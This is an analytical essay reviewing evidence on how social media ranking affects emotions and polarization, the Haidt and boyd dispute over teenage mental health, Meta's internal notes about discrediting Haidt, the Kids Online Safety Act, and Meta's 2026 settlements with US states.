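These ratings describe people's reactions to a tweet they have just read. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether the feelings last. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X, and had a language model score every political post in their feeds for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence and distrust of other people. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed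 at least four. After three days with unchanged feeds, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The experiment lasted ten days, and *Science* published the study in 2025.

People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger, by 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by almost 4, when asked inside the feed. Extra hostile posts had roughly the opposite effect. The day after the experiment, the researchers asked participants about their emotions over the previous week and found no significant difference, so the anger had either faded quickly or been too slight to remember.

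Longer experiments have not found a lasting effect on adults' wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven weeks. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months and also found none. Three rankings promoted or added posts that might bridge political divides, and one of those three also moved toxic posts down. The fourth added posts showing politicians and groups defying stereotypes, and the fifth added news. On the whole, people with the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences than people with ordinary feeds, especially when their feeds included the added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

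These participants were adults, so the results don't settle the argument about teenagers' mental health.

### What people come to believe

The evidence is weakest for lasting attitudes, such as opinions on a policy or how warmly people feel toward the other party. Researchers usually measure this warmth on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Effect on attitudes |
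|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, three months | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked, seven weeks | 1,206 on X | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in warmth |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, seven weeks | 3,759 on X | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, one week | 1,256 on X | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
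| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, up to six months | 9,386 on three platforms | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

For some time, the Meta result was the best reason to think that critics blamed ranking too much. A companion study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, supported this view. It substantially reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources, with no measurable effect on their attitudes. But Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in these comparisons was probably milder than usual.

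Gauthier and colleagues' study of X gives another reason for caution. Turning ranking off did not change users' opinions, just as it had not on Facebook, but turning it on did. Of the chronological-feed users who were switched to the ranked feed, 41% disliked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who were switched were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25% compared with 20%).

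The likely explanation is that people kept following the accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed. An experiment that only turns ranking off can therefore miss an effect that ranking had years earlier. The explanation isn't certain, because the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it and may react differently from everyone else. The shift also occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, on one platform in one summer.

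Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party, and Gauthier and colleagues did not. But Piccardi's team removed about 91% of the hostile posts that participants would have seen, which is a much bigger change than switching people between X's two feeds, as Gauthier's team did. Piccardi's experiment shows that the contents of a feed can make people colder towards their opponents, but not that X's ranking had done so.

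The effect in the six-month experiment is small and less certain. Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, and if these were independent and none had really changed, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the size of the change is close to what Piccardi's team found. The alternative rankings also increased the time people spent on X by about 20 seconds a day, but slightly reduced it on Facebook and Reddit. So commercial pressure doesn't fully explain why X keeps a more divisive feed.

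Creators can persuade people however a feed is ranked. DiResta, Lubin and colleagues (2026), in *What's Influencing Politics Online*, discuss the algorithm and trusted creators as two layers of influence. In an experiment Lubin helped run during the 2024 election, researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Those paid to keep watching moved towards more liberal positions, and creators who seldom discussed politics had more effect per political video. Participants trusted those creators more, which is good support for boyd's interest in one-sided relationships.

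None of this supports the claim that feeds are the main cause of American polarization. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap in warmth between the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so it was widening long before ranked feeds existed. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also found that slanted video recommendations did little to polarize viewers over a short period. But boyd's essay is mainly about what people see and do on the platforms, and the evidence that ranking affects those is much stronger, so the charge of overstatement applies more to people who blame the algorithm for what users believe than to boyd.

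### Effects beyond one person's feed

These experiments measured how posts affect readers, but ranking also affects which posts people make. Suppose a creator wants as many viewers as possible and can make something like either of the two posts in the scoring example. When a comment is worth 15 likes, she makes the provocation. If a comment were worth one like, she would make the friendlier post, which would score 0.22 to the provocation's 0.11. But if researchers change the weights for only 5,000 volunteers among millions of users, she won't notice and will keep making provocations. The volunteers therefore can't see the friendlier posts she would make if the weights changed for everyone.

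A chronological feed has the same limitation, because it contains posts by people who have already learned what ranking rewards. According to documents about Facebook's 2018 change, for example, a political party in Poland told the company that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook, but it was also well placed to know why it had changed its posts.

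Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would adapt. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to fake whatever the new formula rewarded. Milli and colleagues warn that their snapshot may understate the long-term effect on what people post, while the changes in readers' feelings may not last.

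Some researchers have tried to study these wider effects directly. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalised ranking with rewards for engagement divided audiences and led them to more extreme material. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model of how posts spread to estimate how a chronological feed would affect a whole debate. In the model, the debate became less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues had found no change in individuals' polarization. The result depends on how well the model represents real users, but it shows how a public debate could change while each person's survey answers stay the same.

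The experiments also can't test boyd's historical claim that ranking helped creators to replace friends. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, nearly all the posts in both kinds of feed came from news, activist, entertainment or official accounts. Chronological order would hardly have filled those feeds with friends, but we still don't know whether friends would have kept posting if the platforms had never ranked feeds. Better evidence might come from a platform that introduced ranking in some countries before others, if it released records of how often people posted to their friends before and after.

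Teenagers respond to these rewards too. The Cyberbullying Research Center reports more cases in which they mock or "expose" a classmate to gain followers. The victim may be almost anyone who will draw an audience, whereas earlier research had mostly found cruelty between young people who knew each other and had fallen out. If a boy films a girl tripping in a school corridor because such clips attract viewers, switching her own feed to chronological order won't protect her.

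## Teenage mental health and how much blame platforms deserve

A platform may share the blame when it gives an audience to a boy who humiliates a classmate to gain viewers. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, blames platforms for a much larger problem, the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since the early 2010s. His book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) persuaded many parents and politicians, but not boyd. Muffett, in *Essential Sunday Reading*, quotes a post in which boyd accused Haidt of cherry-picking research and "playing into parents' anxieties".

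### Haidt's argument

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause*, present seven lines of evidence. Three are testimony, from young people, from the adults around them and from inside the companies. The other four are academic: correlations, studies that follow people over time, experiments, and comparisons of places that got the technology at different times. They arranged the evidence like a civil trial because they knew that thousands of real ones were coming, according to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*. Their argument runs roughly like this:

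1. Teenagers' distress rose in many countries from the early 2010s.
2. The rise began soon after teenagers got smartphones and could use social media at any hour.
3. Testimony, experiments and company documents show that social media harms many young users.
4. The harm reaches millions of teenagers, enough to change national figures.
5. Making children wait until 16 for an account would cost little, so governments should do it.

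There is good evidence that teenage distress rose. Haidt, in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, says the rise began around 2012 in five English-speaking countries. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data, and rose significantly only in South Korea. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and one of Haidt's main critics, says that teenage violence, drinking and pregnancy have fallen to historic lows, in a talk quoted by Masnick, a technology writer openly hostile to Haidt. Those improvements are compatible with more distress, because a teenager who spends the evening at home is less likely to drink or fight and may also be lonelier.

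The timing alone is weak evidence, since much else changed in those years. Haidt and Rausch therefore ask separately whether social media is safe for teenagers now and whether it caused the rise in the 2010s. They admit that the second question is harder. To answer it, they mainly argue that a product that injures millions of teenagers could plausibly have affected the national figures.

Haidt and Rausch's estimates of scale are rough. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to an estimated 39 million American social media users aged 10 to 19 and get 5.7 million, although 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million. The rate may also be wrong for other ages and platforms. Still, even a tenth of either total would be a great many children, and Odgers doesn't deny that harm happens online. The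 two sides mostly disagree about depression and anxiety.

### The argument of boyd and Odgers

boyd gave a short version of her own argument on 30 October 2026:

1. The problems of struggling teenagers "cannot be explained by their tech use".
2. Removing technology will therefore not solve their major problems.
3. Some teenagers would lose a lifeline, such as the phone from which they text a crisis line.
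4. Adults who focus on technology fail the teenagers who most need help.

boyd bases this view on her fieldwork and on what she saw at Crisis Text Line. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2026) adds that exposure to violence, stress at school and economic hardship are still the most powerful predictors of young people's mental health problems. She also reports that parental deaths from drug overdoses and firearms more than doubled in the United States between 2011 and 2021, the period in which many people blame social media for teenagers' worsening mental health. These deaths cause terrible distress to the children who lose a parent, but they can't explain why life satisfaction fell in dozens of other countries.

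A comparison in the World Happiness Report (2026) supports Odgers's emphasis on school. For girls in the UK and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use. In the sample of 47 countries, it was six times as large. The comparison doesn't show which problem is easier to fix. A government can set a minimum age for accounts, but it would struggle to raise a girl's sense of belonging from the bottom tenth of her classmates to the top tenth.

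The lifeline argument depends on what teenagers would lose. boyd's example is a cell phone, but a teenager can text a crisis line from a phone with no social media on it, so a minimum age for accounts would leave that lifeline in place. The argument is stronger for teenagers who find support on the platforms. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 52% of American teenagers said that what they see on social media makes them feel more accepted or supported through tough times. In *Essays*, Haidt says an article he wrote with two colleagues shows that marginalised teenagers would benefit most from regulation. Even if he is right on average, regulation could cut a few of them off from the only people they can talk to.

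The disagreement about what to do therefore depends partly on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Haidt and Rausch ask only whether social media is more likely than not to be harmful, because they think children would lose little by waiting if it turned out to be safe. boyd thinks some children would lose a great deal. A country that introduces an age limit could test this by comparing hospital admissions for self-harm and contacts with crisis lines before and after the change, among children just below and just above the limit.

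### One set of correlations, two readings

In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that research on social media and health "shows small effects and weak associations". Odgers quotes this to support her view, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the report in the Senate. Haidt and Rausch reply that the report also has a long chapter on harms to individuals, and that Zuckerberg answered the historical question when people had asked him about safety.

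The figures allow both readings. Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies in 2022 and found almost no correlation (r = 0.01) between social media use and a combined measure of wellbeing. The correlation was 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety. The combined measure mixes symptoms of illness with things such as social wellbeing, a problem Haidt and Rausch call "blending". A teenager who becomes more anxious but feels closer to her friends could end up with much the same total.

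A weak correlation between social media use and depression can go with a doubled risk for the heaviest users, because most teenagers are not at the extremes and depression has many other causes. People can therefore truthfully report whichever number suits their argument. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for only 1.7% of the variation (0.13 squared), which sounds negligible. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour.

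Neither number shows whether the use or the symptoms came first. In a study of 6,595 American adolescents, heavy use predicted later symptoms such as depression and anxiety. Odgers has argued that young people who are already unhappy use the platforms more, or differently. A recent review found effects in both directions for screen time in general. A 2025 study, which Haidt and Rausch mention in a note, found that use did not predict later symptoms in boys or girls. On balance, these studies suggest that heavy use has some effect, though something else could still cause both the use and the symptoms.

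### When people cut down

Randomised experiments deal with this problem better, and Haidt and Rausch discuss several attempts to combine their results. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and concluded that they undermine the claim that less social media would improve teenagers' mental health. Thrul and colleagues divided the same experiments by how long they lasted. Burnell and colleagues pooled 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants. The results below are in standard deviations (SD), and a positive number means people felt better after cutting down.

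| Analysis | What it measured | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | All 27 experiments | 0.09, with a margin of error that includes zero |
| Thrul and colleagues | Those shorter than a week | −0.18 |
| Thrul and colleagues | Those longer than a week | 0.16 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Depression | 0.19 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Anxiety | 0.28 (0.17 with no studies excluded) |
| Burnell and colleagues | Wellbeing | 0.22 |

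Dividing the experiments by length makes sense if people miss their apps for a few days and then feel better. The division would be more convincing if researchers had planned it in advance, because anyone who divides a dataset in enough ways will find a subgroup with an effect. The participants also knew they had cut down, and many had probably heard that it would be good for them. Many were college students, so the trials may miss what years of heavy use do to a 12-year-old. Still, the experiments give a reasonable basis for expecting a small average improvement in young adults who cut down for more than a week.

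A small average effect could still matter. Haidt and Rausch use a wellbeing questionnaire with an average score of about 51 and a standard deviation (SD) of about 7. Researchers have treated a score below 41 as a sign of probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD, about a point and a half, would reduce this to 5.0%, moving about a third of those people out of the probable depression range. An effect of 0.09 SD, mentioned in WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*, is one many scholars would consider trivial, but it would reduce the share to 6.4%, a fall of about a sixth. Both results assume that everyone improves by the same amount and that the improvement lasts.

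In 2020, Meta ran an experiment called Project Mercury, which asked a randomly selected group of users to deactivate Facebook for a week. According to Meta's summary, these users reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The company called off further work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative". The objection has some force, because people who expect to feel better often say that they do, but Meta could have published the result with that warning. The public learned of the experiment in November 2025, from filings by school districts suing the company.

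Comparisons between places avoid the problem of expectations. Researchers found that mental health worsened in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States after fast internet arrived, mostly among the young and especially among women and girls. Fast internet brings much besides social media, so this is only indirect evidence. The spread of Facebook provides more specific evidence. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, and symptoms of mental illness increased soon after it reached each campus. That timing counts against the idea that Facebook merely attracted unhappy students.

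The college result complicates both sides' arguments. The students had no iPhones and, for most of that time, no Facebook news feed, so neither can have caused the early increase. But boyd studied the same kind of site. She stands by her research on Meta's older products and calls the current ones so degraded that they are "unrecognizable", but if the college result is right, the older Facebook did some damage too.

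### Losses that an average hides

Suppose that social media lowers the wellbeing of 5% of users by one SD and raises everyone else's by 0.05 SD. The average effect is

(0.05 × −1) + (0.95 × 0.05) = −0.0025

which no survey could tell from zero. Yet 50,000 of every million users would be much worse off. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, the share of people more than two SD below the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.7%, or by about 4,400 people per million. A researcher could correctly report that the average teenager is fine, and a doctor could correctly report more patients.

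Meta's own research suggests that Instagram may harm some teenagers and help others. In a study across six countries, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, and 22% said it improved them. Pew found that a quarter of girls and 14% of boys said social media harms their mental health, while 10% of all teenagers said it helps.

A trial would need about 20,000 people in each group to detect the rise from 2.3% to 2.7% reliably. It could be much smaller if researchers first identified people who are likely to be vulnerable. If half the participants belonged to the vulnerable 5%, the average effect among participants would be almost half an SD, and about 80 people in each group would usually be enough. Researchers could look for vulnerable people among teenagers who have harmed themselves before, or use platforms' logs to find those who binge on posts about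 self-harm. One trial took a step in this direction by recruiting 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 and having half of them limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. That half became less depressed and anxious than the others and slept better.

Researchers could also have each teenager stop and restart several times. If the same few got worse every time they returned, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

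An average can also hide a group that benefits. If 5% of teenagers gained 1 SD because they found people who understood them, and the rest lost 0.05 SD, the average would again be close to zero, though the repeated trial would detect the group that gained. Those teenagers would be the ones boyd worries about, and an age limit that slightly helped most of their classmates could hurt them badly.

### Does boyd understate the technology?

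boyd's interviews turned up many causes of teenagers' troubles, but finding many causes doesn't show that any one of them is small. A product can also worsen a problem that it did not start. Meta surveyed more than 1,000 clinicians, and 81% said that social media exacerbates anxiety disorders in their patients. These are opinions, from people who see only those who seek treatment. But they are opinions about patients who already had a disorder, and those are the teenagers boyd wants adults to help.

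Some effects of social media would be easy to miss in an interview or a text conversation. Half of the girls in Pew's survey said that social media hurts their sleep. A girl who has slept five hours a night for months because of her feed might text a crisis line about her stepfather. She would be right about the problem, and the counsellor would be right to discuss it, but nothing in the conversation would reveal that she might have coped better if she had slept.

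Haidt relies on testimony as well. He and Rausch compare social media to a food allergy, whose effects people notice within minutes and can observe many times, and they argue that young people's complaints are therefore evidence that it causes harm. That is plausible for a bad mood after scrolling, but much less so for a depression that develops over two years. In their poll of Americans aged 18 to 27, 55% of the men wished that TikTok had never existed, compared with 39% of the women. Since Haidt and Rausch think the harm is often greater for girls, regret seems to measure something other than harm.

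The fact that teenagers choose these apps doesn't show that the apps are good for them. In a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But they were willing to pay to give up the apps if most others on their campus did too. This result fits boyd's point that teenagers can hate the companies and still value the products. It also suggests that part of the value comes from not being left out, a problem that a rule for everyone could remove.

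boyd has a good answer to part of the charge. Showing that a cause could be large doesn't show that it is, and the measured effects of cutting down are modest. A girl whose stepfather hits her needs someone to stop him, whatever her phone does to her sleep. Haidt's critics also fear that politicians who have passed an age limit will feel that they have dealt with the problem. Odgers made this point in her 2024 review of the book in *Nature*, where she warned that blaming social media might distract people from the real causes.

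This supports boyd's priorities better than it supports her claim that technology use cannot explain struggling teenagers' problems. The claim is reasonable if it means that technology seldom explains them alone, but the experiments, including the trial with distressed young people, are evidence against it if it means that technology contributes nothing important. boyd also has much better evidence that removing technology will not solve the major problems than for the stronger claim that removing it will not help.

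Haidt's historical claim is open to a similar objection. A drop of 0.2 SD could account for a noticeable part of the rise in distress, but his figure comes from adults who quit for a few weeks while everyone around them stayed online. The effect of a whole generation moving online could be larger, as he argues, because friends stopped meeting in person, or smaller, if the volunteers felt better partly because they expected to. The evidence that heavy use makes some teenagers worse is much stronger than the evidence that social media caused most of the rise.

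### Meta's notes about Haidt

In October 2026, a court filing in a lawsuit over harm to minors made public the minutes of meetings that Meta staff held in March 2023. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026) quotes The Guardian's report. The staff discussed how to "get the academic community to disavow Haidt" and wondered how to "enrage" researchers they could not co-opt, so that the media would stop believing him. They called this a "whisper strategy". It is unclear whether Meta carried it out.

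The same documents show that Meta rebuffed its own staff's attempts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. One executive hoped that "Gellman", presumably the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman, would write a "take-down piece". Heer (2026) quotes Gelman's reply in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* that nobody at Facebook or Meta had ever contacted him about Haidt. Gelman had received research money from Facebook, De Bruyckere (2026) reports in *Meta wilde wetenschappers tegen Jonathan Haidt opzetten*. De Bruyckere, who has his own doubts about Haidt's claims, was disgusted by the plan and pointed out that it also damages the credibility of independent critics.

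Odgers wrote that an article in The Times had suggested that Meta paid her and others to criticise Haidt. She denied this, saying that Meta doesn't fund her research and had never approached her to influence what she says. Heer found no direct reference to her in the unsealed notes. He also found that the article never says Meta paid her, though it makes her disagreement with Haidt look suspicious.

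boyd responded the next day with "No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt". She has worked in the technology industry for much of her career, though never for Meta, which she calls "unethical to the core". Such suspicions were not new to her. When she presented the 2008 task force's findings, she writes, Richard Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, told her to go and find different data. A reporter for the television series Frontline later spent weeks questioning her about the research, then apologised and said that her assignment had been to expose boyd as a fraud working for the industry. The reporter had found nothing of the kind and dropped the story.

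boyd also writes that representatives of the National Academies told her she could not speak to members of their committee, because Haidt had called her a corporate shill. This is her account of what other people said about him, so it doesn't establish what he told them. In their published case, Haidt and Rausch argue with their critics about method. They describe themselves as making "the case for the prosecution" and urge people to read Odgers's review alongside it.

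The dates help to clear boyd of taking part in the plan, because she published her main findings about teenagers in 2008 and 2014, and Meta's staff held their meetings in 2023. Neither the dates nor Meta's hostility to Haidt shows whether boyd or Haidt is right. If a pooled estimate mixes one-day experiments with three-week ones, it has that flaw regardless of who funded it, and other researchers can check by analyzing the two groups separately.

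Industry funding matters more for the research as a whole. A company that pays for ten studies and publishes only the five with the smallest effects will mislead anyone who averages them, even if the researchers did nothing wrong. O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, compares Meta's conduct with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay agreement about cigarettes. She and her colleagues examined high-profile research on social media and found that at least half of it had ties to the industry. We can't tell from such ties which studies are wrong, but they are a good reason to want to see the unpublished ones. Meta could start by releasing the data from Project Mercury, including how long its users had spent on Facebook and how they felt before they stopped.

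## Risk, harm and laws that require safer design

In a 2024 essay quoted in Pixel Envy's *Risks and Harms, and Youth and Social Media*, boyd separates two questions that she thinks the public debate often confuses, "Does social media harm teenagers?" and "Can social media be risky for teenagers?" A harm is an injury that has a cause and has occurred, while a risk is a possibility of injury that depends on circumstances. Someone can agree that Instagram is risky for a 14-year-old without believing that it injures 14-year-olds in general. boyd writes that slipping between the two words creates confusion and "political openings". Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms* called the essay a must-read.

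### Skis, cars and cribs

Skiing is risky, but few people would say that it harms teenagers. Parents accept the danger because it is easy to see and because skiing would be no fun without it, so they pay for lessons and a helmet. But some of the danger comes from the equipment. Lessons won't help much if a binding doesn't release in a fall, and the skier may break a leg that a better binding would have saved.

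In 1968 an American appeals court let a man sue General Motors because his steering column had struck him in the head during a head-on collision. Car makers used to argue that crashes were the driver's responsibility, and General Motors had not caused this one. But the court held that crashes are foreseeable, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care that its design doesn't make them needlessly dangerous. The company would be liable only for the injury that the design had added.

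Some cribs used to have a side that slid down so that parents could lift a baby out without bending. Millions of babies slept in them safely, so a study of the average baby would have found nothing wrong. But the side could come loose and trap a child, sometimes because a parent had assembled the crib wrongly. Cribs with fixed sides served the same purpose, and US regulators banned the sliding design in 2011 after linking it to at least 32 deaths since 2000.

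boyd's distinction is useful to a parent, who has one teenager to think about and can watch how she copes. It is less useful for judging a company with millions of users. Suppose a feature raises each user's yearly chance of a serious injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. For any one teenager, this is a small risk that will probably come to nothing. Among ten million teenagers, it means about 1,000 extra injuries a year, and the company can predict that number without knowing who will get hurt.

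### When the maker is at fault

American judges have a rough formula for deciding when someone should have prevented an injury. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. Few precautions work perfectly, so it makes sense to let P stand for the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

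Suppose a platform lets any adult message any teenager, but could instead make strangers wait for the teenager's approval by default. Among its million teenage users, 60 a year come to serious harm through such messages, and the new default would reduce that to 20. If each case counts as a $1 million loss, the change prevents $40 million in losses. It costs $2 million in engineering and $10 million in lost messages that teenagers would have welcomed, valued at $10 per teenager. The total of $12 million is less than $40 million, so the company is at fault if it doesn't make the change. But if most of the strangers would find the same teenagers on another app, the change might prevent only five cases, or $5 million in losses, and the company could reasonably decline to make it.

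The strangers are guilty in both versions. Whether the company is also at fault depends on how many cases its own change would prevent, which neither of boyd's questions covers. Her work also helps expose a weakness in the formula. The $10 is an average, and a message from a stranger with the same illness may be worth far more than that to an isolated teenager.

### What the Kids Online Safety Act would require

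Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022. Blumenthal is the former attorney general who, by boyd's account, told her to find different data. *Techno-legal Solutionism* (Angel and boyd, 2024) examines the version that reached the Senate in December 2023. Its "duty of care" would require platforms to take "reasonable measures" in designing and running their products to prevent and mitigate listed harms to minors, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, addiction-like use, bullying and sexual exploitation.

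Lawmakers have tried several other ways to protect children online.

| Approach | Example | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | Ask a parent before collecting data from a child under 13 |
| Limits on content | Child Online Protection Act (1998) | Keep material that is harmful to minors away from them |
| Specific design rules | Another section of KOSA | Limit autoplay and location sharing for minors |
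| Responsibility for outcomes | KOSA's duty of care | Take reasonable measures against depression, bullying and other harms |
| Age limit | Australia's minimum age law (in force since December 2025) | Take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts |

boyd's 2011 survey showed how families got round the age bans that followed the consent rule. Courts blocked the 1998 limits on content because they violated free speech.

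Together with Angel, a legal scholar, boyd criticizes the duty of care. They call it "techno-legal solutionism", a legal version of the solutionism trap, because it requires companies to eliminate social problems through design. They compare it to ordering car makers to prevent every accident. They object much less to specific design rules, which they compare to seatbelt laws.

This comparison exaggerates, because a company that took reasonable measures would have met the duty even if some of its users became depressed. But Angel and boyd's argument doesn't depend on it. They think the bill's supporters assume that design causes the listed harms, that companies can prevent them by changing the design, and that companies will do this without removing speech that helps teenagers.

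### Three assumptions

Angel and boyd cite research against the claim that design causes the harm. Like the 2008 task force's review, this research links much of the danger online to troubles offline. Bullying also persists in schools, even though they have good reasons to stop it. But design can still be one cause among several, as in the 1968 case, where the driver could sue even though the steering column had not caused the crash.

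He still had to prove that it had made his injuries worse, which is much harder to prove for depression. A doctor can often tell which wound came from a steering column. The measured effects of social media on mental health are averages, which are of little use for working out how much a feed added to one girl's illness.

Angel and boyd are more persuasive about what companies can control. A platform can't make a girl's classmates include her, or ensure that news of a hurricane frightens nobody. Angel and boyd contrast KOSA with a proposed data security law that would require companies to protect personal data from unauthorised access. Companies do this within their own systems, and an inspector can check it, but anxiety happens outside those systems and is hard to measure.

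KOSA would also leave companies unsure of what counts as reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would issue only non-binding guidance, and a new council would recommend measures. Until the council did so, platforms and attorneys general would have to work out what "reasonable" means. Some companies would probably respond with what Angel and boyd call "performances of safety", such as a new button that few teenagers use.

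Angel and boyd worry that a company that fears a lawsuit will remove any speech a politician might call harmful. A platform earns very little from a support group for transgender teenagers and could spend millions defending it in court. Angel and boyd cite remarks by Blackburn about protecting minors from "the transgender", and they expect some attorneys general to use the law with similar aims. Companies have removed too much before. Craigslist closed its entire personals section in 2018, after Congress voted to make websites liable for facilitating sex trafficking but before the bill became law.

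The bill says that platforms need not stop minors from deliberately searching for content. This safeguard would protect a boy who already knows what to search for, but it would do less for one who can't yet name what is troubling him and might have found the group through a recommendation.

Angel and boyd also worry that the bill will draw effort away from measures with better evidence, such as mental health care for everyone and school programmes that teach social and emotional skills. They may be right about politicians' attention, but they don't show that a design law would make Congress spend less on either.

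In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a package of online safety bills by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators call essential, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and sent it to the full Senate. The two chambers would still have to work out their differences, as Hagen (2026) notes in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

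### The case for a duty to design safely

People can support design duties without believing that Instagram alone causes depression. A company decides whether a 13-year-old's account starts out public, whether adults she doesn't know can message her, whether it sends her notifications at one in the morning, and whether the next video plays automatically. It can change any of these for every teenager at once, while a parent can at best change them for one child, and only after finding the setting. If a girl has lost months of sleep, her family shouldn't have to prove that notifications were her only problem before the company has to turn them off at night.

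Angel and boyd accept much of this. They want legislators to stop manipulative design and to consider what a "digital seatbelt" would be. They disagree with KOSA's supporters mostly about whether a law should name the design features or leave companies to identify them.

A law that names specific features is easier to obey and enforce, but its list soon goes out of date. If the law bans autoplay, a company can make the next video start with a slight swipe, and legislators may need years to respond. A general duty would apply to the new feature immediately. It would also put the responsibility on platforms, which know the most because they constantly test features on their users, while legislators rarely see the results.

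The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 combines the two approaches. Services must assess the risks to children and take proportionate measures, and the act lists areas those measures may cover, including algorithms and staff policies. Angel and boyd consider KOSA's duty a watered-down version of the British one. An American law with a regulator who could approve particular measures would answer much of their complaint about vagueness. It would still pose a danger to speech, which American courts protect more strongly than British courts do.

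### Meta in court

New Mexico took Meta to trial over the safety of children on its platforms and won earlier in 2026, Newsday reports. The win supports the view that states can hold a platform liable while researchers still disagree about teenage depression. It doesn't resolve that disagreement, because courts decide whether a company broke the law, not how much a feed changes the average teenager's mood. They usually need to find only that a violation is more likely than not.

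A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. The states alleged that Meta had designed features that drive compulsive use, misled families about the dangers and illegally collected data from children under 13. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying the day before, according to PBS. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, so the case produced no finding about how its products affect teenagers.

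Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years in a multistate settlement over alleged harm to minors. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that $12 billion of this is guaranteed and the rest depends on whether rivals accept similar obligations. Texas made its own agreement, which brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too soft.

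The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the design terms. Users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 am unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must silence notifications at night and during school hours, stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that isn't personalised. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It has a year to introduce age checks that distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults. The Massachusetts Attorney General says users won't have to submit government identification.

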